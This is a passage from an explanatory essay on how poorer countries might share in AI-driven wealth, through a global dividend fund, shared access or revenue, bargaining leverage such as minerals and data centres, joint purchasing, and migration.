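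The best precedent in *Windfall Trust*, a recorded talk by Yelizarova, is the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, an American tribe that pays each member $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from casino revenue. Tribal law protects the payments, and the tribe keeps children's shares in trust until they grow up. A global fund would have no government of its own to protect it. Yelizarova lists possible legal forms for the fund, such as a Swiss association, a Guernsey trust and a waqf, which is a permanent Islamic endowment. A court in Guernsey could protect money the fund already had, but it couldn't make a Californian company pay into the fund unless the company had signed a contract to do so.

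The Windfall Trust helped survey 1,041 people in 64 countries about how such a fund should work. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports that 64% would start where people are poorest, even if AI had not caused their poverty, and 67% wanted cash to go straight to individuals. Only 9% preferred government grants or better public services. Most respondents were under 35 and all had reliable internet access, so the survey largely missed the people most respondents would pay first.

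### Sharing access, computing or revenue

Governments could also agree to share AI itself. Access to models is the easiest thing to share, because serving another customer costs far less than building the model. If the developer in the Leeds example sold its service at cost in poor countries, a customer there would pay £10,000 instead of £25,000. HIV treatment is an encouraging precedent. Its price fell from more than $10,000 a year in 2000 to less than $100 about a decade later, after Indian companies began selling generic copies.

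Computing would be harder to share while chips are scarce. During the COVID pandemic, rich countries bought most of the early vaccines. COVAX, the scheme for supplying everyone else, had hoped to deliver two billion doses in 2021 but did not reach its first billion until January 2022. An agreement that reserved computing for poor countries would probably face the same problem in a shortage, when they would need it most. In 2026, 1% of the biggest American AI companies' infrastructure spending would be about $7.5 billion.

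Cheap access would not replace lost wages, so poor countries would also want a share of the revenue. Apart from the UN tax talks, the closest precedent is the 1982 Law of the Sea treaty, which declares deep-seabed minerals the common heritage of mankind and provides for countries to share the proceeds of mining them. The United States never joined, and in 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under American law instead.

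Some proposals go much further than a dollar a day. The Global Justice Project's *Global Justice Report* (2026) sets out a plan under which average income would converge to €5,000 a month in every country, closing a sixteenfold gap. The plan combines worldwide redistribution with changes to finance, energy and consumption. It shows how far a dollar a day is from equality, but the countries that would have to pay have never accepted anything close to it.

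### Whether rich countries would pay

The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* points out that large, lasting transfers from rich to poor countries have little precedent. The main donor governments gave about $210 billion in aid in 2024, roughly 0.33% of their national income. The UN target, set in 1970, is 0.7%. Several of the largest donors, including the United States, Germany and Britain, have since cut their aid.

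Climate finance has a similar record. In 2009 rich countries promised poorer ones $100 billion a year by 2020. They reached that amount two years late, and most of the public money was loans. In 2024 they set a new goal of $300 billion a year by 2035, which is still less than a sixth of the cost of paying each person a dollar a day.

Larger transfers have usually served the donor's interests or taken place within a political union. The Marshall Plan cost the United States around 1% of its output a year, but it lasted only four years and strengthened American allies against the Soviet Union. The European Union has moved money from richer to poorer members for decades. Its members share a market and a parliament, yet the whole EU budget is only about 1% of their income.

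A reader of The Argument's article replies that AI could make rich people so much richer that even a small fraction of them could give an amount that is very large by today's standards. The same applies to governments. If donor countries kept giving a third of 1% of their income and their economies grew by 18% a year, aid would reach $2 trillion in about 14 years, compared with 65 years at 3.5% growth.

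Donors have not become more generous as they have grown richer. In the early 1960s, they gave about half of 1% of a much smaller income. But if growth were 18% a year, even halving today's share would delay the dollar a day by only about four years. The reply is therefore convincing for a small payment if growth is extreme, but much less so for the first decade, when exporters could already be losing jobs, or for payments large enough to keep up with incomes in the host countries.

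### What importers could bargain with

A country without frontier developers does not have to rely on the generosity of the countries that host them if it controls something those countries need. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, argues this in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* (2026). He expects most countries without frontier models to suffer the disruption from AI and get little of the benefit, so he thinks their governments should ask what will still be scarce once intelligence is abundant.

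Leicht proposes that these countries build data centres quickly and rent them to American developers. In return, any model sold in the United States would also be sold in these countries. He wants them to make these deals with companies instead of the American government, whose policy is volatile. If Washington later tried to cut a country off, Nvidia or Anthropic would lobby against it to protect their investments there.

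This could secure access to AI, but it would not bring back the profit. To get part of the income, a country would also have to ask for shares in the developer or a right to tax its sales, for example.

How long a country could keep bargaining depends on what it has:

| What the country controls | Examples | Would the leverage survive full automation? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-making machines and memory chips | Netherlands, Japan, South Korea | Only until machines could build replacements elsewhere |
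| Minerals | Chile, Congo, Indonesia | Yes, unless the hosts found other deposits or substitutes |
| Energy and sites for data centres | Gulf states, Norway, Canada | Partly, but many countries could compete |
| Customers | European Union, India | Only while people had money to spend |
| Local data | India, Nigeria | Very little, because developers need to copy data only once |

The Netherlands has some of the strongest leverage today, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But those machines contain American technology, and the Dutch government has already blocked sales of them to China under American pressure. Leicht also warns that the United States could replicate foreign industries at home. He wants governments to modernise their countries' factories and stop foreign investors from buying them cheaply. A country whose leverage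 will fade should exchange it for shares, which would last longer than a promise of access.

A large market would give a country less bargaining power just when it needed that power most. Developers care about access to India because Indians can pay, but if automation eliminated most Indian wages, losing those customers would cost developers much less.

Leicht's most ambitious idea is for allied democracies to build a frontier model together. He estimates that it would cost about $500 billion over four years and expects that to rise by $100 billion for every six months of delay. If the European Union, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand all joined, the annual cost would be less than 0.5% of their combined output. They would need about three million advanced American chips and, at first, American coding agents, and the United States could withhold both. Leicht thinks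 the project probably won't happen. If it did, its members would become hosts, while a country like Malawi would gain only another foreign supplier to choose from.

### What the poorest countries could do together

Minerals are the best bargaining asset many poor countries have. In 2025, China's limits on rare earth exports helped it win concessions from the United States. But China also dominates the refining of those metals, while most African producers export ore or lightly processed metal. Indonesia brought nickel refining into the country by banning ore exports in 2020, though Chinese companies own much of the resulting industry.

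A group of producers could try to raise prices together. Oil exporters roughly quadrupled the price of oil in 1973–74, but a similar group of copper exporters, including Chile and Zambia, never managed to control the copper price. In a country of 20 million people that mines a million tonnes of copper a year, an extra royalty of $1,000 a tonne would raise $50 per person a year. Paying everyone a dollar a day would take $7,300 a tonne. Buyers would switch to other mines unless nearly all producers charged a royalty that high.

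The Argument warns that whoever held power in a country could keep the income from its automated mines instead of sharing it with the population, which would make a coup extremely profitable. A mineral agreement that paid part of the royalty directly into people's accounts would reduce this danger, though a new government might cancel the payments.

Countries without valuable minerals could still buy AI together. At $5 per pupil, a ministry buying tutoring for a million pupils would spend $5 million a year, while a group of countries with 100 million pupils would spend $500 million, enough to make American and Chinese developers compete on price and language support. The group could also insist on models it can keep running if the supplier leaves. Joint buying would save money and make supply more secure, but the gains would be worth far less than $2 trillion.

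### Moving to where the income is

Migration already gives people from poor countries a share of rich countries' income. A worker who leaves a $2,000 job in Malawi for a $30,000 job in Britain gains more than almost any aid programme could give her. Her employer gains too, and she pays tax. The Argument considers this mutual benefit by far the strongest case for open immigration policies, and expects that case to no longer hold if machines replace human labour.

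After full automation, a migrant might still qualify for public payments. If a host country paid each resident $20,000 a year, admitting one more person would cost as much as paying 55 people abroad a dollar a day. Voters would probably oppose admitting many people on those terms. Rich countries can also admit migrants without sharing much with them. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up more than four-fifths of the population but get few of the benefits that oil income funds for citizens.

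Migration is more useful before automation than after it. Rich countries still need carers and builders, and migrants who became citizens while that demand lasted would have a claim to any payments the country later made to its citizens. A Honduran family with a relative who had become a US citizen this way could keep receiving money from him even if he never worked again. If he received $20,000 a year and sent home a tenth, the family would get $2,000 a year, slightly more than a dollar a day for each of five people.
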